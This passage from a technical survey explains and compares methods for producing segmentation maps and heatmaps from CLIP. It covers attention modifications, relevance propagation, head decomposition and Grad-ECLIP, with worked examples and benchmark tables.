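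| Patch | Ordinary attention | Value only | Query-query attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (0.06, 0.93), grass | (1, 0), dog | (0.83, 0.15), dog |
| Dog's body | (0.21, 0.78), grass | (0.4, 0.5), grass | (0.71, 0.25), dog |
| Grass | (0.81, 0.16), dog | (0, 1), grass | (0.04, 0.96), grass |

Ordinary attention reverses the labels. Using only the values corrects the head and the grass but still mislabels the ambiguous body. Query-query attention corrects the body by mixing in the head's value.

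In the SCLIP paper, the average mIoU over eight benchmarks was 14.1 percent for raw CLIP, 30.3 percent for MaskCLIP and 38.2 percent for SCLIP. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from stopping CLIP's own mixing, and the rest came with SCLIP's new attention.

The choice of projection matters little, as long as both patches being compared use the same one. On PASCAL VOC, SCLIP reached 59.1 percent with CLIP's trained query and key projections, 57.5 percent with no projection, and 57.1 percent with a single random matrix, so the trained projections are hardly better than random ones for finding similar patches.

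When Wang and colleagues restricted CLIP's original attention so that each token attended only to its best-matching key, mIoU on PASCAL VOC fell from 18.8 to 14.8 percent. If the attention were merely too spread out, this should have raised mIoU. The strongest matches must therefore often be unhelpful, which supports CLIP Surgery's claim that the attention links the wrong regions.

### Normalized self-self attention

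In SCLIP, as in CLIP Surgery, tokens with unusually long vectors can attract too much attention. Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Everything*, correct this in their Grounding Everything Module (GEM) by scaling every projected token to length one. For a projection matrix $W$, GEM computes

$$p_i^0=\frac{x_iW}{\|x_iW\|},\qquad p^{k}=\operatorname{normalize}\!\left(\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p^{k-1}(p^{k-1})^\top}{\tau}\right)p^{k-1}\right)$$

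and then uses the result to mix the values:

$$O_W=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p^K(p^K)^\top}{\tau}\right)V$$

The temperature is $\tau=N\sqrt d\,/\sum_i\|x_i\|$ for $N$ tokens, so it adapts to each image without tuning. GEM does this separately with the query, key and value projections, then adds the three outputs and divides the sum by two. *VideoGEM* (2025), which extends the method to actions in videos, describes this last step as an average. GEM collects the results over the last four layers on a second path like the one in CLIP Surgery.

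Repeating the attention step makes similar tokens more alike, so they form clusters. One repetition worked slightly better on PASCAL Context, which has more categories per image, and two on PASCAL VOC. Bousselham and colleagues partly attribute the clustering to projections that shrink the distances between tokens. But scaling each projected token to length one cancels any overall shrinking, so the shrinking can't be the main reason. The success of SCLIP's random projections also suggests that the trained projections don't need any such special property.

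Most of GEM's individual changes have small effects. Adding normalization and the adaptive temperature to value-value attention raised its score on PASCAL VOC from 41.9 to 44.4 percent. Combining all three projections raised it to 45.1 percent.

Bousselham and colleagues also measured background highlighting more directly. For each object mask they computed

$$\frac{S_{\text{obj}}-S_{\text{bg}}}{S_{\text{obj}}+S_{\text{bg}}}$$

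where $S_{\text{obj}}$ and $S_{\text{bg}}$ are the average cosines between the object's name and the patches on and off the object, with negative cosines set to zero. The result was negative at every layer of raw CLIP. With GEM it became positive in the last layers. Yet raw CLIP's patches separated objects from backgrounds about as well as GEM's when the researchers compared patches only with one another. CLIP's patch tokens therefore distinguish the dog from the grass, but they don't match the right words.

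A test on OpenImages V7, a dataset with almost 6,000 categories, is also closer to a heatmap test than ordinary segmentation is. For each category present in an image, the researchers rescaled the map to the range 0 to 1, thresholded it at 0.5 and compared the result with points that people had marked on and off the object. Raw CLIP scored 27.6 percent, MaskCLIP 42.0, CLIP Surgery 47.8 and GEM 50.9. Here too, the gain from raw CLIP to MaskCLIP is more than half of the total improvement.

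### The residual connection

The residual connection in the last block adds the incoming tokens to the attention output. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this connection causes the noise in CLIP's maps by segmenting COCO-Stuff images with each part separately, using ViT-B/16 and ordinary query-key attention. The incoming tokens alone gave an mIoU of 0.01 percent, the attention output alone 11.6 percent, and their sum 4.4 percent.

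The reason seems to be a few channels whose values grow very large in CLIP's later layers. Nearly all tokens share these large values, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes one token from another. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine of 0, but adding a third value of 100 to both raises it to 0.9999. DINO, which was trained without captions, doesn't have this growth.

ClearCLIP removes both the residual connection and the feed-forward step from the last block, and uses query-query attention for what remains:

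$$X^{\text{visual}}=\operatorname{Proj}\!\left(\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QQ^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V\right)$$

The averages over five datasets for ViT-B/16 show how the changes combine:

| Last block | Query-key attention | Query-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Residual and feed-forward kept | 12.6 | 27.3 |
| Residual and feed-forward removed | 27.6 | 37.5 |

Changing the attention raised mIoU by about 15 points, as did removing the residual connection and the feed-forward step together. Making all three changes raised it by about 25 points. With query-query attention, removing only the residual connection raised mIoU from 27.3 to 33.7 percent, while removing only the feed-forward step lowered it slightly, to an average of 25.9 percent. The feed-forward step lowered mIoU only after the residual connection was removed, probably because that removal gave it unfamiliar inputs.

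These results mean that mixing between patches is only part of the problem. With the residual and feed-forward step removed, CLIP's original attention does about as well as MaskCLIP, which averages 28.0 percent on the same datasets. Part of SCLIP's gain over MaskCLIP may also come from weakening the residual, because SCLIP adds two attention matrices together, which roughly doubles the attention output relative to the residual.

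Lan and colleagues conclude that the residual features contain less local information. However, MaskCLIP segments images fairly well using values that are a linear function of the same incoming tokens after normalization, so the local information must be in those tokens. That information can match the text only after the last layer's value and output projections convert it, and the residual connection skips both.

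GEM keeps the residual, which may also explain why it performs poorly when applied to the last layer alone. Bousselham and colleagues report an mIoU of 4.8 percent on PASCAL VOC in that setting, compared with 43.8 percent for the last two layers. They attribute the stability at greater depths to the skip connections. A single attention output may be too small to outweigh the residual, but they don't test whether removing the residual would improve the one-layer result.

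### Favouring nearby patches

None of these attention weights depend directly on where patches are in the picture. In SCLIP, neighbouring patches on the same object can therefore have quite different attention maps. Neighbour-Aware CLIP (NACLIP), which Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, developed to correct this, adds a bonus for nearby patches to the attention scores. If $r_i$ is the position of patch $i$ on the grid and $\text{sim}_{ij}$ is the usual score between two patches, the weights are

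$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\text{sim}_{ij}+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|r_i-r_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

The bonus is 1 at the patch itself and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$. It can multiply a patch's weight by at most $e\approx2.7$ relative to a distant patch, so a distant patch that matches strongly can still receive more weight.

Hajimiri and colleagues report a large improvement over CLIP even when they set all the similarity scores to zero and keep only the bonus, which makes the attention weights the same for every image. The improvement is further evidence that values from a patch and its surroundings already match text well. The amount of mixing still matters. When Wang and colleagues limited CLIP's own attention to a small window, it scored 42.9 percent on PASCAL VOC with a window three patches wide and 28.1 percent with one seven patches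 wide. MaskCLIP, which is equivalent to a window of one patch, scored 43.4 percent.

### Segmentation scores

Lan and colleagues compared four of the methods on five datasets that don't include a "background" category. The table gives mIoU in percent. All columns use ViT-B/16 except the last, which gives the average over the same datasets for the larger ViT-L/14.

| Method | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Average | ViT-L/14 average |
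|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP | 41.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | 74.9 | 26.4 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP | 78.2 | 33.0 | 21.1 | 29.1 | 14.6 | 35.2 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 80.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 | 34.5 |

The SCLIP row for ViT-B/16 comes from a rerun without SCLIP's changes to the category names. SCLIP's published average is 37.1 percent, almost equal to ClearCLIP's. ClearCLIP's advantage is much clearer with ViT-L/14, where the residual is larger relative to the attention output. But no method in the table does better with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/16. GEM also scored lower with ViT-L/14 on all three of its datasets.

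The table leaves out GEM, which scored 32.6 percent on PASCAL Context, compared with 30.5 percent for CLIP Surgery in the same tests. The ClearCLIP paper lists GEM's score beside an identical 32.6 percent for ClearCLIP, but ClearCLIP's score includes a background category, while GEM's covers only the 59 foreground categories. On those 59 categories, ClearCLIP scored 35.9 percent.

Differences of a few points between papers may come from the test setup. MaskCLIP's score on PASCAL VOC with a background category is 28.6 percent in the GEM paper, 38.8 in the ClearCLIP paper and 43.4 in the SCLIP paper. SCLIP's score on that dataset rose from 56.5 to 60.4 percent when its developers enlarged the images and divided them into overlapping windows. That gain is larger than the difference between SCLIP and ClearCLIP on most of the datasets above.

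### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later methods also use attention from earlier layers. *ITACLIP* (2024) combines self-self attention with attention maps from the middle layers. Wang, Yan and Kang (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, argue that previous changes to CLIP's attention discard useful context from the rest of the image. Their method, GCLIP, mixes query-query attention with attention from the blocks where tokens that store global information first appear. It also suppresses some channels of the values.

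Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) note in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* that a repair to the last layer inherits problems from earlier layers. Their method, LHT-CLIP, replaces abnormal tokens, strengthens selected attention heads and reweights the features, all without a second vision network. They report state-of-the-art results on eight benchmarks.

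Another approach takes the attention weights from a different network. According to *OV-Stitcher* (2026), ProxyCLIP uses DINO's features to make CLIP's patches more consistent. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2025) instead feeds CLIP's output back into its attention. This improved results when applied to query-key attention, self-self attention and attention from other networks, including DINO and SAM.

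The average reached 44.0 percent in *Looking Beyond the Window* (March 2026), whose method uses the same settings for every dataset. Some competing methods tune their settings for each dataset, which raises their scores but makes them less general. The new method added 1.2 points to ClearCLIP, 0.6 to ProxyCLIP and 1.6 to SCLIP. These gains are small compared with the 16-point gap between raw CLIP and MaskCLIP in the SCLIP paper, so most of the improvement came from the earliest and simplest change. Training with labelled masks still gives much better results on some datasets. Wang and colleagues put typical supervised scores at around 40 percent on ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, where ClearCLIP reached 16.7 and 23.9 percent.

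### Why good segmentation doesn't explain the score

The success of MaskCLIP shows that CLIP's values contain local meaning that the last block's ordinary patch outputs obscure. That makes the values useful for finding objects, but MaskCLIP's map, like CLIP Surgery's, leaves out the attention weights that enter CLIP's score. In the one-head case above,

$$F_I\cdot F_T=\sum_i a_i\,\big(\mathcal F(v_i)\cdot F_T\big)$$

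Suppose a dog patch has a match $\mathcal F(v_i)\cdot F_T$ of 0.9 with "dog" and a weight $a_i$ of 0.05, while a grass patch has a match of 0.2 and a weight of 0.4. The dog patch contributes 0.045 to the sum and the grass patch 0.08. MaskCLIP would correctly highlight the dog, even though the grass contributed more to the image's match with "dog". A real CLIP network has several heads with different weights, and a vision transformer also adds the class token's accumulated features, so the map leaves out even more of what determines the score.

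Self-self attention weakens the connection further. In the three-patch example, the dog's body gets the right label because 57 percent of its output comes from the head. The body is therefore bright in the heatmap for "dog", even though its own value matches "grass" better. This is useful for segmentation, which should mark the whole animal, but it credits the body with evidence from the head. That may partly explain why MaskCLIP did better than CLIP Surgery on Zhao and colleagues' deletion test.

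NACLIP gives nearby patches a bonus based on an assumption about images, not on anything CLIP computed. When the weights come from DINO, an object's outline in the map can also come from DINO, even if CLIP's score did not depend on that boundary.

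## Relevance propagation and decomposition by attention head

MaskCLIP and its successors produce cleaner maps by discarding the attention weights that CLIP used. Other methods keep those weights and use them to trace the score back to the patches. GAME does this with gradients, while Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition splits the image embedding into one term for each combination of layer, head and patch.

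### GAME step by step

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents GAME, a method designed to work on any transformer, including those that mix image and text tokens. CLIP's image and text encoders don't exchange information, so an image heatmap needs only GAME's self-attention rule, with the text embedding held fixed.

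1. Compute the score $s(I,T)$.
2. For each layer $l$ and head $h$, take the gradient $\nabla A^{l,h}$ of the score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar A^{l}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\big(\nabla A^{l,h}\odot A^{l,h}\big)^{+}$$

4. Start with the identity matrix, $R=I$, and go through the layers from first to last, replacing $R$ with $R+\bar A^{l}R$ each time.
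5. Take the class token's row of the final $R$, drop the entry for the class token itself and put the rest back on the patch grid.

The product in step 3 estimates how much the score gained because one token drew on another. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own content. Over $L$ layers the steps amount to

$$R=(I+\bar A^{L})\cdots(I+\bar A^{2})(I+\bar A^{1})$$

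Take a network with two layers, two heads, a class token, a dog patch and a grass patch. In the last layer, only the class token's row has gradients, because the final patch tokens don't affect the score. With made-up numbers, that row is:

| | Class token | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 1, gradient | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
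| Head 2, gradient | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average of positive products | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Suppose the same calculation for the first layer gives

$$\bar A^{1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10&0.20\\0&0.10&0.40\\0&0.05&0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

with rows and columns in the order class token, dog, grass. After the first layer $R=I+\bar A^{1}$, and after the second the class token's row has these entries:

$$\text{dog: }0.10+0.15\times1.10+0.06\times0.05=0.268$$
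$$\text{grass: }0.20+0.15\times0.40+0.06\times1.10=0.326$$

The last layer alone assigns more relevance to the dog, but the final map is brighter on the grass. Most of the difference comes from the first layer, where the class token attended directly to the grass. The grass gains another 0.06 of relevance through the dog patch, which had absorbed some information from the grass. GAME can trace such indirect routes, which a single-layer map would miss.

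Setting negative products to zero also changes the result. Without that step, the last layer's averages would be 0.13 for the dog and 0.02 for the grass. The grass's product in head 1 was negative, which is evidence against "dog", and GAME discards that evidence before averaging the heads.

### Sparse attention and patchy maps

On CLIP, GAME tends to produce maps of scattered spots. Zhao and colleagues describe CLIP's attention as extremely sparse, with a few patches receiving nearly all the weight, and suggest that this is why attention-based explanations work poorly. Step 3 multiplies attention weights by gradients, which makes the map sparse too. A patch with a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.5 gets a product of 0.0005, while a patch with a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.05 gets 0.02, forty times as much. The map therefore leaves most of a dog dark if the class token attends to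 just three patches on its head, and it highlights a patch of sky if the class token attends to that patch and the patch stores information about the whole image.

A patchy map may still be faithful, because a low value on the dog's back is correct if the class token collected almost nothing from there. Bright spots can still mislead, because a highlighted patch of sky may hold information that came from the dog in an earlier layer. GAME follows such transfers through attention, but it treats every residual connection as passing on exactly one unit of a token's own content, even if the token has lost most of that content by then.

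The method has several names, which makes results hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues call it GAME, *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the name CheferCAM, and other papers use Bi-Modal or HilaCAM.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

GAME's values don't add up to the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers developed for image classifiers in 2015, is built around a total that stays the same. It starts with the output as the amount to distribute, called relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer before, then the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. For a linear layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{jk}$, the basic rule is

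$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{x_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k,\qquad \sum_jR_j=\sum_kR_k$$

If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 4 and −1 from its inputs, those inputs get relevance 8 and −2, which total 6. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the same principle for transformers, where the contributions in each layer sum to the output they explain.

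Whether relevance is conserved depends on the rule and the network. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) tested several rules on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional image classifier. One common rule passes relevance only through positive contributions, so it cannot pass relevance on when both inputs to a residual sum are negative. It lost a median of 45 percent of the output at such points, and adding a fallback for this case restored the total. Perfect conservation doesn't ensure a good explanation, since a rule that assigned the entire score to one corner pixel would also conserve it.

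Relevance propagation needs additional rules for transformers because attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. Early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward steps. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the calculation at the attention heads because it used the results to rank heads rather than to make a heatmap. This version is called "partial LRP" in comparisons of heatmaps.

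A newer rule, from *Revisiting LRP* (2025), also sends relevance to the codes that mark each patch's position. On DeiT, a vision transformer trained as a classifier, maps made from this positional relevance alone did about as well as the baseline without it. They covered whole snakes and birds, while the baseline picked out a few patches. *LibraGrad* (2024) corrects imbalances in the gradients. With this correction, a simple method that multiplies inputs by gradients improved by 21 to 28 percent on four measures on MLP-Mixer-L, an image network without attention. Both results are for ordinary classifiers, so they don't show how well either rule would divide CLIP's cosine similarity between an object and its background.

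### LeGrad

LeGrad uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights, as GAME does, but doesn't multiply it by the weights. At each layer it averages all the tokens into one vector and compares that vector with the text to get a layer score $s^l$. The value of patch $j$ is

$$E_j^{l}=\frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial s^{l}}{\partial A^{l,h}_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

where $n$ is the number of patches. LeGrad then averages these maps over the layers and rescales the result.

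Attention outputs a weighted sum of values, so the derivative of its output with respect to a weight is the value that the weight multiplies. In the one-head example used for MaskCLIP, the dog patch had a match of 0.9 with the text and an attention weight of 0.05, while the grass patch had a match of 0.2 and a weight of 0.4. The gradient of the score with respect to each weight is the patch's match, so LeGrad would highlight the dog. GAME multiplies each gradient by its weight and highlights the grass. LeGrad therefore avoids patchiness by measuring how much the score would rise if the patch received more attention, while GAME's product is closer to what the patch contributed. LeGrad's layer scores also include the final patch tokens, which CLIP's score ignores.

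On OpenImages V7, Bousselham and colleagues report an overlap score of 48.4 percent for LeGrad with ViT-B/16, compared with 5.9 percent for GAME. Much of this gap probably comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5. If one patch of a dog has a value of 1 and the rest of the dog has 0.3, only that one patch passes the threshold. In the GEM paper's test on the same dataset, also with a threshold of 0.5, even CLIP's raw similarity map scored 27.6 percent.

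### One term for every layer, head and patch

Gandelsman and colleagues don't use gradients. Their starting point is the sum of layer contributions that makes up the final class token, and Grad-ECLIP uses a similar layer sum. They then divide each attention contribution further. In layer $l$, the class token receives

$$a^{l}_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

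where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention to token $i$ in head $h$, token 0 is the class token itself, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the head's value projection with its part of the output projection. Multiplying each term by CLIP's final projection $P$ gives a vector in the space shared by images and texts:

$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1},\qquad F_I\cdot F_T=\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h}\cdot F_T+\varepsilon$$

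The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains the feed-forward steps and the initial class token. Dividing every term by the lengths of the two embeddings gives the cosine and leaves each term's share of the total unchanged.

Adding the terms by patch gives a heatmap, and adding them by head shows how much each head contributed. Suppose two heads contribute these amounts to the score for "dog":

| | Dog patch | Grass patch | Total for head |
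|---|---|---|---|
| Animal head | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Location head | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Total for patch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The heatmap's values are 0.09 for the dog and 0.05 for the grass. Unlike GAME's map, it can keep negative terms and shows that nearly all the grass's contribution passed through one attention head.

Layer normalization complicates the sum, because it rescales the final class token using that token's own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

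$$\operatorname{LN}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\odot x-\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Gandelsman and colleagues record $\mu$ and $\sigma$ when CLIP processes the image and treat them as fixed. They absorb the multiplying factor into $P$ and split the part in brackets equally among the $c_{i,l,h}$. The equal split adds the same amount to every patch, so it doesn't change how the patches rank. But removing a patch's contribution would also change $\sigma$, so the score wouldn't fall by exactly the value on the map.

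The decomposition counts only direct contributions, so in the GAME example it would assign to the dog the 0.06 of the grass's value that came through the dog patch. It also leaves out any effect an early layer has on where later layers attend.

### Which layers matter and what their heads respond to

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation. They replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images, then measured zero-shot accuracy. Replacing all the feed-forward contributions lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points for ViT-B/16, 1.1 for ViT-L/14 and 1.7 for ViT-H/14. Replacing the contributions of every attention layer before the last four also had little effect, while replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically.

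These results weaken CLIP Surgery's claim that feed-forward steps push features toward wrong labels, at least for the class token. They don't refute it, because mean ablation keeps any push that is the same for every image. Later layers also received the original outputs, so an early layer could still have a large effect through what the last four layers compute from its output.

Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so it can be described in words. The team's TextSpan algorithm collects a head's outputs over many images and finds the candidate sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation among them. It then removes that direction and repeats the search. The candidates were 3,498 general image descriptions written with ChatGPT.

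In ViT-L, the top sentences for one head were all about letters of the alphabet. Others dealt with the number of people, with colours, or with places such as Arizona, Cyprus and Seoul. When the researchers kept only the directions for sixty sentences per head in the last four layers and averaged everything else, classification accuracy fell only from 75.3 to 72.8 percent. Not every head has a clear role. The top sentences for one head mention a police car, Laos and an alpine chalet. The labels also depend on the list of candidate sentences, since the algorithm can't identify a property that none of them mentions.

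### Segmentation with the decomposition

To test the heatmaps, Gandelsman and colleagues segmented 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They first subtracted the average map over all ImageNet class names. Since the terms are dot products, the result equals

$$\sum_{l,h}c_{i,l,h}\cdot\big(F_T-\overline{F}_T\big)$$

where $\overline{F}_T$ is the average class embedding. The map thus explains why the image matches "dog" better than it matches the average class.

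*LeGrad* repeats this comparison, and so do Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 52.8 | 33.6 | 54.4 |
| Partial LRP | 61.5 | 40.7 | 72.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.3 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 69.2 | 47.5 | 78.3 |
| Decomposition, original paper | 75.2 | 54.5 | 81.6 |
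| Decomposition, *LeGrad* paper | 73.0 | 40.3 | 81.4 |
| Decomposition, Kazmierczak and colleagues | 76.8 | 57.1 | 82.9 |
| LeGrad | 77.5 | 58.7 | 82.5 |

The same decomposition has an mIoU of 40.3, 54.5 or 57.1 percent depending on the paper. Its mAP (mean average precision), which normally doesn't depend on a single threshold, varies by only 1.5 points. The maps were therefore probably similar, and most of the difference in mIoU came from how each team turned them into masks. LeGrad's four-point lead over the original result is small compared with the 16.8-point spread in mIoU between papers.

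The first four rows are identical in all three papers, so the later teams apparently copied them. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the Chefer row to an earlier LRP-based method, while the other two papers attribute the same numbers to GAME, by the same researchers.

The decomposition's map mostly highlights the object, even though it includes the class token's attention weights, which MaskCLIP leaves out. So in photographs with one main subject, much of CLIP's direct evidence for distinguishing the right class comes from patches on the object.

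### Removing location heads on Waterbirds

CLIP does use the background in other cases, and the decomposition can help show how. Waterbirds is a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. A model that relies on the background will classify a landbird over water as a waterbird.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan labels, picked out the heads that seemed to respond to locations, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. They didn't retrain anything. The accuracies for ViT-L/14, in percent, were:

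| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 | 94.9 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73.1 to 84.2 percent. Almost all of the gain came from birds on mismatched backgrounds, as expected if these heads were carrying the background into the score. When such a head causes CLIP to misclassify a landbird, a "waterbird" heatmap that marks the water is correct.

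Removing the location heads raised accuracy on the worst group by 25 points, but this was only 15 points more than removing ten random heads, which raised it to 57.7 percent in the best of five trials. The advantage over random removal was 5 points for ViT-B/16 and 6 for ViT-H/14. In these two networks, accuracy on waterbirds over water also fell, by 5.6 and 7.5 points, because the background had been helping there. ViT-L/14 is still 22 points less accurate on landbirds over water than on landbirds on land, so some of the background's influence must come through other heads or through indirect effects.

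In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) also removed the location heads from ViT-L/14 and got a smaller gain, with worst-group accuracy rising from 44.5 to 61.8 percent. On CounterAnimal, which compares photographs of animals in easier and harder settings, removal lowered accuracy on the harder photographs from 66.1 to 62.5 percent and widened the gap to the easier ones from 15.8 to 19.4 points. Location heads evidently carry useful information too, and removing them doesn't always reduce reliance on the background.

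Yeo and colleagues looked for the responsible heads without reading text labels. Using images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, they found the heads that contributed more when CLIP was wrong than when it was right. Averaging out those heads and strengthening the ones that favoured the correct bird raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6 percent.

They argue that the heads behind these errors link a background to a kind of bird, and that different heads recognize the background itself. When they used CLIP to classify the background instead of the bird, removing the background heads reduced accuracy much more than removing the linking heads. Heatmaps of the linking heads highlight both the bird and its surroundings. If this is right, one can't always sort heads into "object" and "context", because the head that causes the error may depend on both.

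### Concept hallucination

Kazmierczak and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tried to make such a division for concept bottleneck models, which classify an image by first scoring it for named concepts such as "beak" or "column". They call it concept hallucination when CLIP gives a high score to a concept that the image suggests but doesn't contain.

They compared images of one class with and without a given part, and images of another class that never has that part. The first three columns give average CLIP scores.

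| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part absent | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the images without the part scored higher on average than those with it. Guessing would give 50 percent. CLIP's score for "beak" depends much more on whether the picture shows the right kind of bird than on whether the beak is visible. Close-ups explain some of this, because they tend to raise the score and are more common among the images without the part.

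Their method, CHILI, starts from the decomposition's separate map $A_{l,h}$ for each head. It smooths the map with a median filter, $f_m$, to remove isolated bright patches of the kind that store global information. It then uses images with hand-drawn masks to give each head a weight $w_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1 according to how well its maps overlap the named concept:

$$A_{l,h}^{\text{Object}}=w_{l,h}\,f_m(A_{l,h}),\qquad A_{l,h}^{\text{Context}}=(1-w_{l,h})\,f_m(A_{l,h})$$

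The split is by head, not by position in the image. If a head usually responds to objects but responds to the sea in a particular photograph, most of that response still counts as "object".

The object part raised the mIoU for ImageNet classes from 57.1 to 60.2 percent. It helped less with hallucination. For detecting whether a part is present, the AUC (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI. Much of the false evidence for an absent beak must therefore come through heads that usually locate objects well, or from tokens that had already absorbed information about the rest of the bird.

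When Kazmierczak and colleagues built classifiers from the object part alone, accuracy fell slightly on all three datasets, with the largest drop on ImageNet, from 73.6 to 72.8 percent. They attribute the losses on ImageNet and MonumAI to missing context that had helped classification. CHILI's object map is therefore better for locating the named object, but it omits some of the evidence CLIP used to classify images correctly.

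## Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues introduced Grad-ECLIP in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and later added a user study, more ablations and a version for ResNets. Like Grad-CAM, the method uses gradients to weight feature channels, but its features are the values that the class token collects in the last attention step, which feed directly into the score. It also weights each patch, much more evenly than CLIP's own attention does. GAME instead multiplies CLIP's attention weights by their gradients, which makes its maps patchy, and LeGrad drops the attention weights.

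### From the score to the patches

The derivation starts from the same layer sum as Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition, but leaves out the feed-forward steps. With $x^0$ for the initial class token, $o^l$ for the attention output of layer $l$, and the final normalization and projection $\mathcal P$ treated as linear, the image embedding is

$$F_I\approx\mathcal P(x^0)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathcal P(o^l)$$

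With both embeddings scaled to length one, the score is their dot product, so it also splits into one term per layer. Zhao and colleagues take the last layer's term, $f(o)$, and approximate it by a weighted sum of the channels of $o$:

$$f(o)\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}$$

These weights give the approximation the same gradient as the score. The attention output is itself a weighted sum of patch values, $o_c=\sum_i\lambda_i v_{ic}$, where $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of patch $i$'s value and $\lambda_i$ is the attention that the patch receives from the class token. Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives one term per patch, and the heatmap keeps the positive part of each:

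$$f(o)\approx\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic},\qquad H_i=\max\Big(0,\;\lambda_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic}\Big)$$

The text affects the map only through the channel weights $w_c$, since the values and the spatial weights $\lambda_i$ come from the image alone.

Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* that the inner sum is the gradient of the score with respect to the patch's attention weight, $\partial s/\partial\lambda_i=\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$. The map therefore shows the same kind of quantity as LeGrad if the spatial weight is removed, and becomes GAME's product for a single layer and head if CLIP's softmax attention is used as the weight.

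### Replacing the softmax

CLIP's softmax attention is so sparse that using it as the spatial weight gave heatmaps that looked like the raw attention map. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the softmax with a 0–1 normalization of the query-key similarities:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i-\min_j(q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_j)}{\max_j(q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_j)-\min_j(q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_j)}$$

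In this example, a photograph has three patches and the text is "dog". There are two channels, with weights $w=(0.6,-0.2)$, and the values are $(1.0,0.2)$ for the dog's head, $(0.8,0.4)$ for its body and $(0.3,0.6)$ for the grass. The channel sum for the head is $0.6\times1.0-0.2\times0.2=0.56$. The attention scores below are the inputs to the softmax.

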